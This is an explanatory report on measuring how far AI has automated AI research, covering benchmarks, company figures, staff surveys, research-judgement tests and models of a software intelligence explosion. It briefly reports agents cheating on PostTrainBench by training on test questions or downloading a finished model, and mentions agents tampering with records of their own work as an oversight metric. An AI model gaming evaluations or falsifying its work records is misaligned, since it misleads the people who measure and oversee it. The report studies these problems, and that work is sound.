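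PostTrainBench covers a larger part of the job. It gives an agent ten hours on one powerful chip to train a small language model to do well on a particular benchmark. The model can already predict text but hasn't learned to follow instructions. In early 2026 the best agent's models averaged about 23%, compared with 51% for the versions trained by the models' own developers. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model, so a high score that nobody has investigated may be weaker evidence of research ability than a low score achieved without cheating.

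Anthropic has its own test of how much Claude can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of a more powerful model, had made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

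In all three tests, the designers choose the problem and decide what counts as success. The tests therefore give evidence of how well AI carries out research, but an AI could get full marks without knowing what a company should study next.

### What the companies record

Company records cover actual research instead of test problems. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish some figures about their own work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports another Anthropic figure, the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. OpenAI's latest results are in its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises them.

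| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits (early 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Research work AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Agent workdays per human workday | Less than 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Success without help on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
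| OpenAI | Success without help on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

All of these figures rose quickly, and the increases would be hard to dismiss. But they measure very different things, and none measures the percentage of AI research that AI has automated.

AI can write a high share of code while replacing very little of the work people do. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day still writes 100 and now has Claude add another 700. Output is eight times as high and AI's share is 87.5%, but the AI hasn't taken over any of the engineer's old work. That probably isn't what happened at Anthropic, where one employee reported not having written any code for about five months, but the share of code alone can't show whether AI replaced engineers'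 work or only added to it.

Lines of code also differ greatly in value. An AI might write 2,000 lines that draw charts, while a person writes five that fix a fault in the next model's training. Anthropic acknowledges that eight times as much code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Code that passes its tests may still be unacceptable to the *maintainers*, the people who look after a program and decide which changes to accept. For example, it may duplicate existing code or be too confusing for anyone else to edit safely. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. In one METR study of AI agents from 2024 and 2025, open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in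 late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026, though they didn't all agree.

**Share of research work.** Anthropic's figure, which rose from 1% to 26%, is closer to what forecasters want to know because it covers research as well as code and excludes work that needed close supervision. It still depends on how somebody divides research into tasks and weights them. AI could complete 26% of the tasks while doing a much smaller share of the work that matters most, as in the earlier law firm example.

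**Agent workdays.** OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays means that agents run for about 25 hours in total for every eight hours a researcher works. It measures running time, so an agent that solves a problem counts the same as one that runs all night without making progress. The figure could also understate the agents' contribution, since METR finds that AI is typically several times faster than people on tasks it completes.

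Spending on AI has the same weakness. In August the median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day by November. Researchers presumably think the agents are worth using, but OpenAI pays far less than list price for its own models, and high spending doesn't show that the agents helped make any discoveries.

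OpenAI's success rates are more useful than either of the other two measures because they measure results, but they vary widely by task. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The overall rate therefore depends on which tasks researchers hand over. If half the tasks were of each kind, the agents would succeed at 52%. If three-quarters were monitoring, the rate would be about 66%, even if the agents had not improved.

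The changing mix of tasks could also hide progress. OpenAI found that researchers delegated harder tasks as the year went on, which would lower the success rate even as the agents improved. Researchers also don't delegate tasks at random, so a 46% success rate on delegated tasks doesn't mean that AI could do 46% of all research tasks of that length.

AI also did much of the grading. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify each session as a success or failure and left out the uncertain cases. Anthropic used Claude to judge Claude's coding sessions, and by that measure Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. An AI judge can grade far more sessions than people can, but it may miss the same mistakes the agent did.

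Some of OpenAI's most convincing evidence is a by-product of ordinary work, which nobody had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in a main internal channel, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions have moved to another channel run by people. Attendance has fallen at the sessions several teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. This is good evidence that agents have taken over a lot of troubleshooting, but not that they can do the rest of a researcher's job.

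OpenAI has also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to do to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text. It might take up little text even if AI did all of it, because a decision to cancel a six-month project can fit in one sentence. But OpenAI writes that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, which is why it describes its present system as a research intern. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

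### Asking researchers how much faster they are

Staff surveys are a direct attempt to measure the overall effect. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds this plausible but thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

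There is good reason to be careful with staff surveys as evidence about risk. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on one and concluded that the survey results were of little use for this purpose. It criticised the number of people surveyed, the framing and granularity of the questions, and people's general inability to give well-calibrated answers on the subject.

METR had already found that programmers can misjudge how AI affects their speed. In early 2025, it had 16 experienced open-source programmers do real tasks from their own projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

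The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is almost no evidence about Anthropic in 2026. The misjudgement is still relevant, because people may be no better now at estimating how long a task would have taken them without the tools.

A randomized experiment avoids relying on such guesses, but it is getting harder to run. When METR repeated its study with newer tools, some programmers avoided taking part, or held back certain tasks, because they didn't want to work without AI. The tasks they held back were probably the ones where AI would have helped most, so the experiment would tend to underestimate the speed-up. An AI company running such an experiment would face the same difficulty, and would also have to slow down some of its own research by doing it without AI.

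### Why two correct calculations can disagree

Even perfect records of everyone's time wouldn't give one speed-up figure, because AI changes which work people choose to do. Suppose a researcher without AI works 40 hours a week, 10 on coding and 30 on everything else, such as reading results and talking to colleagues. AI then makes coding ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the other work. Because code now takes less time to write, the researcher asks for much more of it and spends half the week coding with AI.

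| Work done | Coding | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old week's work, without AI | 10 hours | 30 hours | 40 hours |
| Old week's work, with AI | 1 hour | 30 hours | 31 hours |
| New week's work, with AI | 20 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| New week's work, without AI | 200 hours | 20 hours | 220 hours |

The speed-up is 40 / 31, or about 1.3 times, for the old week's work and 220 / 40, or 5.5 times, for the new week's work. Both calculations are correct, but the real gain is somewhere in between. The lower figure leaves out the benefit of doing things that used to take too long, and the higher one values all the new code at 200 hours of work, which the researcher would never have spent on it.

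Anthropic's figures include both kinds. The March survey covered projects that people would have worked on anyway, so its figure of four times should be closer to the first calculation. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Nobody was going to spend that long on them, so the fixes were worth something but did not save Anthropic four years of work.

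Anyone who forecasts "a threefold acceleration of research labour" therefore has to specify which mix of work they mean. The researcher in this example would be far below threefold with the old mix and well above it with the new one.

### Picking the easy gains first

The speed-up may also change as the work proceeds. In Cunningham and Shetty's model of AI research, agents take the easy gains first.

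Suppose, for example, that an orchard has 100 apples, 80 of them on low branches. A person with a ladder picks 10 apples an hour from any branch, while agents pick 80 an hour but can't reach the high branches. Someone who watched only the first hour would conclude that agents are eight times as productive as a person. But the agents would run out of apples they could reach after that hour, and the person would need two hours to pick the high ones, even starting on them straight away. The whole orchard would therefore take two hours instead of the ten a person would need alone, a speed-up of five.

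Anthropic's speed test may mostly measure easy early gains. An untuned program probably contains plenty of waste, and an agent that can try hundreds of changes will find a lot of it. Experts have already spent years improving a company's main training code, so the same agent would probably speed it up much less.

The same problem affects forecasts based on company records. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Todd's view that Anthropic's internal data point to nearly full automation by the end of 2027 if the trend continues. Even a straight line from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026, if extended, would reach 100% in November 2027. But if researchers gave AI the easiest quarter of the work first, automating the remaining three-quarters will take more than three times as much improvement.

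New AI models, which have so far arrived every few months, can find harder improvements than earlier ones could. An agent might also find a new set of easy improvements by making it practical to try a kind of research that people had never had time for. The low-hanging-fruit model is a reason to be suspicious of a large early speed-up, but it doesn't imply that progress will stop.

### Better measurements

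In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues conclude that existing data have serious gaps. Most come from benchmarks, which concentrate on software engineering and neglect the choice of research ideas. Even less is known about the consequences of automation, such as whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research, or how often its errors get past human reviewers.

They propose 14 metrics and recommend using several together, because each can compensate for another's faults. Some track how far automation has gone:

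- **Capital share:** how much of a company's research spending goes on capital, such as computing, instead of people. This should rise as AI replaces labour, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive.
- **Researcher headcount:** this might fall as AI takes over, but a company could also keep everyone and do more research.
- **Researchers' time:** how many hours people spend on coding, planning, checking AI's work and so on. This could reveal the human tasks that still hold everything up, though somebody has to record the hours.
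- **Use of computing power:** how much goes to each activity. Outsiders can partly estimate this from public sources.

Other metrics cover human oversight. Companies would record when AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what its agents have permission to do, and any incidents of subversion, such as an agent tampering with the record of its own work. They would also recheck AI's output for defects that reviewers had missed. A rise in AI's role in important decisions would be much more worrying if reviewers were also missing more defects.

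The capital share is more practical than most measures in use today because companies already know what they spend on salaries and computing, and it can't rise just because an agent writes more lines of code. But it is a poor guide to the last stage of automation. If a company spent 95% of its budget on computing and the other 5% on a few people who made every important decision, the capital share would make automation look nearly complete while research still depended entirely on those people. Only a removal test like Cotra's would show that dependence directly.

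OpenAI has started to publish some of this information. Its November report includes sections on where researchers spend their time and on how agent usage compares with the cost of human labour. Companies may withhold more detailed figures because a competitor could use them to decide how to divide its own budget. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry.

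In the most thorough outside inspection so far, METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's data and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because of AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind them. The METR and Anthropic researchers who saw that evidence were very uncertain about how to interpret it.

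## Whether skill at AI research carries over to other work

An AI that can do all of a company's AI research might also be able to run a law firm and manage a building site, in which case automated AI research and AGI would arrive together. But if it is superb at training models and mediocre at most other work, AGI might arrive many years later.

People who expect automated AI research and AGI to arrive together may believe that AI can't take over AI research without general ability, or that AI which takes over AI research will soon build AI with general ability. The order of the milestones depends on both claims.

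| Does AI research require general ability? | Does automating it soon produce general ability? | Order of the milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Makes no difference | AGI arrives no later than automated research |
| No | Yes | Automated research arrives first and AGI soon after |
| No | No | Automated research may arrive long before AGI |

### What AI research requires

In their paper on a possible intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues argue that AI may well automate AI research before most other work, because nearly all AI research happens on computers and much of it has clear measures of success. They add that AI companies understand this work better than other kinds of work, have records of how their own staff do it, and would gain a big advantage over competitors by automating it.

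The measures of success may matter most, because a model can learn by making many attempts and finding out which ones worked. An AI that changes a small training program can often find out within hours whether the change helped. Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to depend more on feedback that is slow, unreliable or expensive. An AI could therefore be good at AI research without being good at law or nursing.

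The objection is that research also requires judgement and long projects, which are hard to score. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that even if AI did every safety research task that has a numerical score, people would still have to decide which scores were worth raising.

In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested AI agents on both software engineering (SWE) and AI research, and described the results in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He gave the agents two software projects that might each take a person 3 to 30 years. With an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders, they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task, improving something that experts had already optimised, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and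 choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

Greenblatt's explanation is that software is often easy to check. An agent can write a set of tests, run its program, fix whatever fails and repeat this for weeks, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Easy checking also helps with training, because the AI company can reward the attempts that worked.

He estimated that AI's 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas was about 20 times its horizon on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be four times. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was only a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. If both estimates are right, the horizon on easily checked software tasks was about 40 to 60 times the horizon on ordinary work at an AI company. These are one researcher's rough figures, but a gap that large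 would be hard to explain by error alone.

Most AI research isn't easy to check in this way, because testing an idea may take an expensive training run and somebody has to interpret the result. Greenblatt therefore expected that AIs that excelled only at easily checked tasks would speed up research only moderately before hitting another bottleneck. But he also thinks much of today's progress comes from fairly dull research, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could still make a large difference if people gave them ideas.

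How much general ability AI needs therefore depends on which version of automated research a forecast uses. AI could reach Cotra's parity threshold, at which losing the AI would hurt research more than losing the people, while people still supplied most of the ideas. Full automation would require AI to supply those ideas too.

### Two tests of research judgement

Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from using expensive resources as efficiently as the best human experts, which he considered much the same as matching their research taste. By October, AI had reached this level of efficiency on one set of small problems. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing which documents to train a small language model on. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same separate coding agent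 always wrote and ran the code. This separated judgement about experiments from programming skill.

Each run could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked through the same coding agent with the same limits, and they kept the best expert attempt at each problem. Their main measure is

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed / chip time the AI needed

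where both times are for reaching the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the AI reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results has doubled about every 15 months with no acceleration, so the recent surge is in how quickly models reach a good result.

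Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI check 540 of the models' submissions for originality. Most tuned a known method or combined several, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this isn't evidence that people are more inventive. We therefore can't tell from this test whether AI could produce an idea that changes the field.

Models did much worse on *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an earlier test with a similar name. It asked them which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, and experienced safety researchers had scored them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, whereas other researchers would have agreed on an estimated 77%. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error for each model was about ten percentage points. *GPT-6.2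 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reran the test in November and found that two other newer models scored near chance.

| | TasteVal | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Design experiments on a given problem | Choose the better of two research proposals |
| Feedback during the test | A score after each completed experiment | None |
| Standard of success | Measured results | Researchers' opinions |
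| Best result | 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts | 60%, compared with 77% for researchers |

The lack of feedback probably explains part of the difference. On four of the TasteVal problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method from the models. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54. If Opus 5.5's multiplier fell by the same proportion, its advantage over the experts would almost disappear. That comparison is unfair to the AI, because the experts could see their scores. Four problems are also too few to rule out chance as the cause of the drop.

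A model's score on *TASTE* also depends on how reliable the human judgements are. Before the safety researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77% by having the researchers talk in twos, then keeping only confident judgements and pairs of proposals whose scores were far apart. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and suspected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. A low score may therefore partly reflect hasty human opinions. But Fable 5 still predicted those opinions less well than other researchers did, even on the pairs where people were surest.

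Greenblatt's agents were worst at coming up with good ideas. Neither TasteVal nor TASTE tests this ability, because TasteVal supplies the problem and TASTE supplies both proposals.

### Judgement outside AI research

If models had learned to design experiments only for machine learning, they should be much worse at designing studies in a field that AI companies have less reason to train for. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested this in political science. They asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each with an important question and a way to answer it. Graders who didn't know which were which compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist.

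The graders preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. From January 2026, they preferred designs from almost every leading OpenAI and Anthropic model to Snyder's. This improvement came within weeks of TasteVal's trend steepening, which suggests that some skill at designing studies carries over between fields. But nobody carried out the studies, and designs that persuaded the graders could still fail in practice.

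The graders still usually judged the models' *questions* less valuable than Snyder's. Hall and Myers aren't sure how to interpret this, because the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. If experts can't agree on what makes a question good, a company will struggle to train a model to ask good ones, and it will be hard to tell whether the training has worked.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead locates the weakness in models' choice of concrete approaches. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 in four areas and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that people published in 2026. The models proposed many of the same tasks and methods as those papers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that the mismatch did not arise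 because the models had seen opportunities that people missed.

The two results conflict less than they seem. A political scientist's design can be convincing because it follows a standard approach, such as comparing towns just either side of a border, while a new machine-learning method has to work when somebody builds it.

### From automated research to general ability

Cotra's argument in Planned Obsolescence doesn't require research skill to carry over directly. She expects AI researchers to build *other* AI that is better at learning, in five steps:

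1. AI reaches parity in AI research, which in effect gives companies millions of researchers.
2. Within about another year it reaches supremacy, when people only slow the research down.
3. The AI that results can learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need.
4. It learns physical skills, such as operating robots, mining, electrical engineering and making chips.
5. After that, the main task is to build enough machines and put AI to work in enough places.

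The third step is the crucial one, because many kinds of work leave few records for a model to learn from. Suppose an AI would need 100,000 well-documented bathroom renovations to learn to manage one, and only 500 exist. No amount of computing power would directly fix that shortage. If AI researchers found a method that needed a thousandth as much data, 100 renovations would be enough.

In Greenblatt's experience, AI's judgement improves more slowly than its other abilities and doesn't transfer well between fields. This weakens the case for expecting an AI that excels at research to be a good manager too. It is a much weaker objection to Cotra, because an AI could build systems that do other jobs well without being able to do those jobs itself.

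A stronger objection is that automated research might improve only some kinds of ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from *broad* ones, which affect the wider economy. Research can speed itself up using narrow capabilities alone. What happens to broad capabilities depends on how strongly they respond to better algorithms, which economists would call an elasticity:

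elasticity = percentage rise in broad capability / percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency

This definition holds for small changes. For large ones, multiplying efficiency by 10 multiplies broad capability by 10 to the power of the elasticity. Suppose AI researchers make algorithms 10 times as efficient every year, but the elasticity falls as companies run out of useful data about other kinds of work.

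| Year | Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Elasticity | Gain in broad capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 0.30 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 times | 0.10 | 26% |
| 3 | 10 times | 0.03 | 7% |

Research would be going as well as ever in the third year, but progress at other work would have nearly stopped. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. They also think progress on easily checked tasks could eventually carry over to tasks that are harder to check.

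The gains might be limited to some kinds of work even within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, so training is only about twice as efficient, and making the improved process free would save only another $0.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when it makes an existing model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. That would count against Cotra's third step, because learning from a thousandth of the data probably requires a new method rather than faster code.

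Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR that the evidence for either limit isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cotra's third step is equally uncertain, because it is a prediction about what millions of AI researchers would discover, and no such workforce exists yet.

### Whether abilities improve together

If a single underlying ability explained most of AI's performance, a model that was better at research would usually be better at everything else. Jaffe and Sherburn found that TasteVal results correlate closely with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general capability.

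A correlation between models' scores on AI research tests and on tests of other work is weaker evidence that the skill carries over than it looks. Newer AI models are better at most things, so scores on almost any two tests will rise together if the models span several years. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies also rise together because both increase with age, although neither affects the other.

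The relationship has also changed since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. The compute multiplier used to double with every 15.7 points gained on Epoch's index. It now doubles with every 4.6 points, so the same gain in general capability comes with more than three times as many doublings. Skill at designing experiments can evidently rise faster than general capability, even though both are rising.

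Comparing models of a similar age reduces the risk that two skills look linked only because newer models are better at both. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) ranked 11 models on its own test of judgement in long tasks and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. GPT-5.5 came second for judgement but eighth for software, while DeepSeek V4 Flash came tenth for judgement and fifth for software. With so few models, the true correlation could be anything from almost nothing (0.04) to very strong (0.89). *TASTE* gives a clearer example of skill not carrying over. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on it, although they were among the best models at general agentic tasks.

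AI's mathematical results in 2026 show how far its abilities now extend beyond programming. Besides solving Navier–Stokes, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, settling a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) mentions the proof, which came through Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced two further results about the gaps between primes.

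These results show that AI can do more than tune and recombine what people have already done. They are weaker evidence that its skill extends to work such as management, because a proof, like a program, is easier to check than the results of such work. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could be superhuman in fields like mathematics and cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to fit that description. Mowshowitz finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

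AI's skill generally seems to carry over well between fields where answers are easy to check, but poorly to work where they aren't. The political science designs are the best evidence that it is starting to carry over better to such work.

### What would favour each view

Some of the evidence that could settle the matter should appear before AI research is fully automated.

| Evidence | Skill carries over | Skill stays narrow |
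|---|---|---|
| Time horizons on work that is hard to check | They grow as fast as those for software | They fall further behind |
| Choosing between research proposals | Models approach experts without special training | Models stay near chance while their TasteVal results improve |
| Data needed to learn a new job | It falls sharply with each generation | Companies keep buying new training material for every profession |
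| Discoveries by AI researchers | Many are new ways of learning | Most make existing methods faster or cheaper |

A higher score on a test like *TASTE* would be little evidence that skill carries over if a company had trained its model on thousands of similar comparisons, because the model would have learned that skill separately. The same is true of a robot that can cook after a year of practice in kitchens. It would be much stronger evidence if a model became good at a job that nobody had trained it for, after about as much practice as a person needs.

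AI's failure at such jobs today is evidence against the claim that AI research requires general ability, since AI is already taking over a good deal of the research. It is only weak evidence against Cotra's argument, because she expects AI to get much better at learning only after it has overtaken people at research. It would be strong evidence against her argument if, two or three years after that point, AI still needed as much data as ever to learn each new job.

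## Whether automated research speeds itself up

How soon AGI would follow automated AI research depends partly on whether the research keeps getting faster. If each improvement brings the next one sooner, AI could gain the abilities it still lacks within a few years of taking over the research. But if each improvement makes the next much harder to find, a company could automate all its research, get one large jump in speed, and then see progress slow down again.

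### How the loop works

A *software intelligence explosion* is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software running on a fixed stock of chips. Software here includes training data and methods as well as code. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

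The loop has five steps:

1. A company runs many copies of its best model as researchers.
2. They find ways to make AI cheaper to run or better at research.
3. The company builds a new model that uses these improvements.
4. On the same chips, it can now run more AI researchers, or better ones.
5. This larger workforce looks for the next improvements.

The automated research workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In METR's RE-Bench tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. If 500,000 tokens equal one researcher's daily work, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and assume that AI with expert research skills would cost no more to run than today's models.

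A huge workforce guarantees only a one-off jump in speed. Researchers can find each idea only once, and AI companies have already found some of the easiest, such as removing duplicated text from training data. For progress to keep accelerating, the workforce must grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

### When each doubling comes sooner

Economists have a standard equation for this race between effort and difficulty:

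dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, E is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

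growth rate = δ × E^λ / A^β

Once AI does all the research, effort depends on the software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^λ / A^β, which is A^(λ − β). It rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

r = λ / β > 1

The ratio r measures the *returns to research effort*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

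Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.5. When software quality doubles, the larger workforce raises the growth rate by 52%, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas cuts it by 24%. Together these make growth 15% faster, and the next doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, r is 0.67. The larger workforce then raises the growth rate by 32%, the difficulty of finding ideas cuts it by 34%, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

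The table shows both cases if the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling | Months if r = 1.5 | Months if r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 5th | 3.4 | 10.4 |
| 10th | 1.7 | 20.9 |
| **All ten** | **35** | **121** |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. They take just under three years in one case and ten years in the other.

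Progress accelerates when r, the ratio of λ to β, is above 1, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between them. If λ were 0.06 and β 0.04, r would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take 99% as long as the last and the acceleration would be hard to notice. Chan and colleagues also point out that r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve forever on the same chips. Nobody knows how far away that limit is.

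### What past research implies about r

Researchers estimate r from how quickly AI software improved as the number of people working on it grew. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares two of these with other published estimates. They include those in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden), and an estimate for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

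| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | Not given | 1–4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The estimate for language models is the most relevant, and its range lies just above 1.

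Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if r stayed at the levels Ho and Whitfill estimated and nothing else held research back. Averaging the estimates for the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

The λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. In Tadepalli's model, λ cannot exceed 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. That delay is fairly small, so the conclusion depends much more on whether r is above 1.

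The estimates of r could be wrong for several reasons. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which leaves out useful work in neighbouring areas and by people who don't publish. The estimates also mostly concern the efficiency of training models, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of running them. But the estimates leave out most improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, so the true r could be higher.

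Another problem is that computing power grew enormously during the period the estimates cover. Some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the apparent progress in software depended on more chips as well as new ideas. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and runs 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Someone who measured only the larger runs would attribute the whole fourfold gain to the method. If the stock of chips stopped growing, companies would benefit less from new methods of this kind.

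Davidson thinks this weakens the case for an explosion only slightly, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their training runs changes little in that time. But that is a guess about what companies do in private, and the published estimates of r are based on much longer periods.

### Experiments need chips

AI systems that do research can generate ideas on the chips they already run on, but they need more computing power to test them. If they generate ideas faster than they can test them, the speed of testing may limit the speed of research.

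Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by designing experiments more carefully. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024, and used a measure called the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, researchers can replace computing power well enough for an intelligence explosion to be possible, but if it is below 1, a shortage of chips would eventually hold up research, however many researchers there were.

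They got opposite answers from two versions of their model:

| Version | What researchers need | Elasticity | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Any computing power | 2.58 | Researchers can largely make up for scarce chips |
| Frontier experiments | Tests nearly as large as the biggest training runs | −0.10 | More researchers barely help without more tests |

The difference comes from whether the price is measured for computing power or for a test nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies spent a larger share of their money on it, which suggests that it can replace labour. But the largest training runs grew so fast that a test of nearly that size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a larger share of their money on those tests, which suggests that they couldn't replace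 them with labour.

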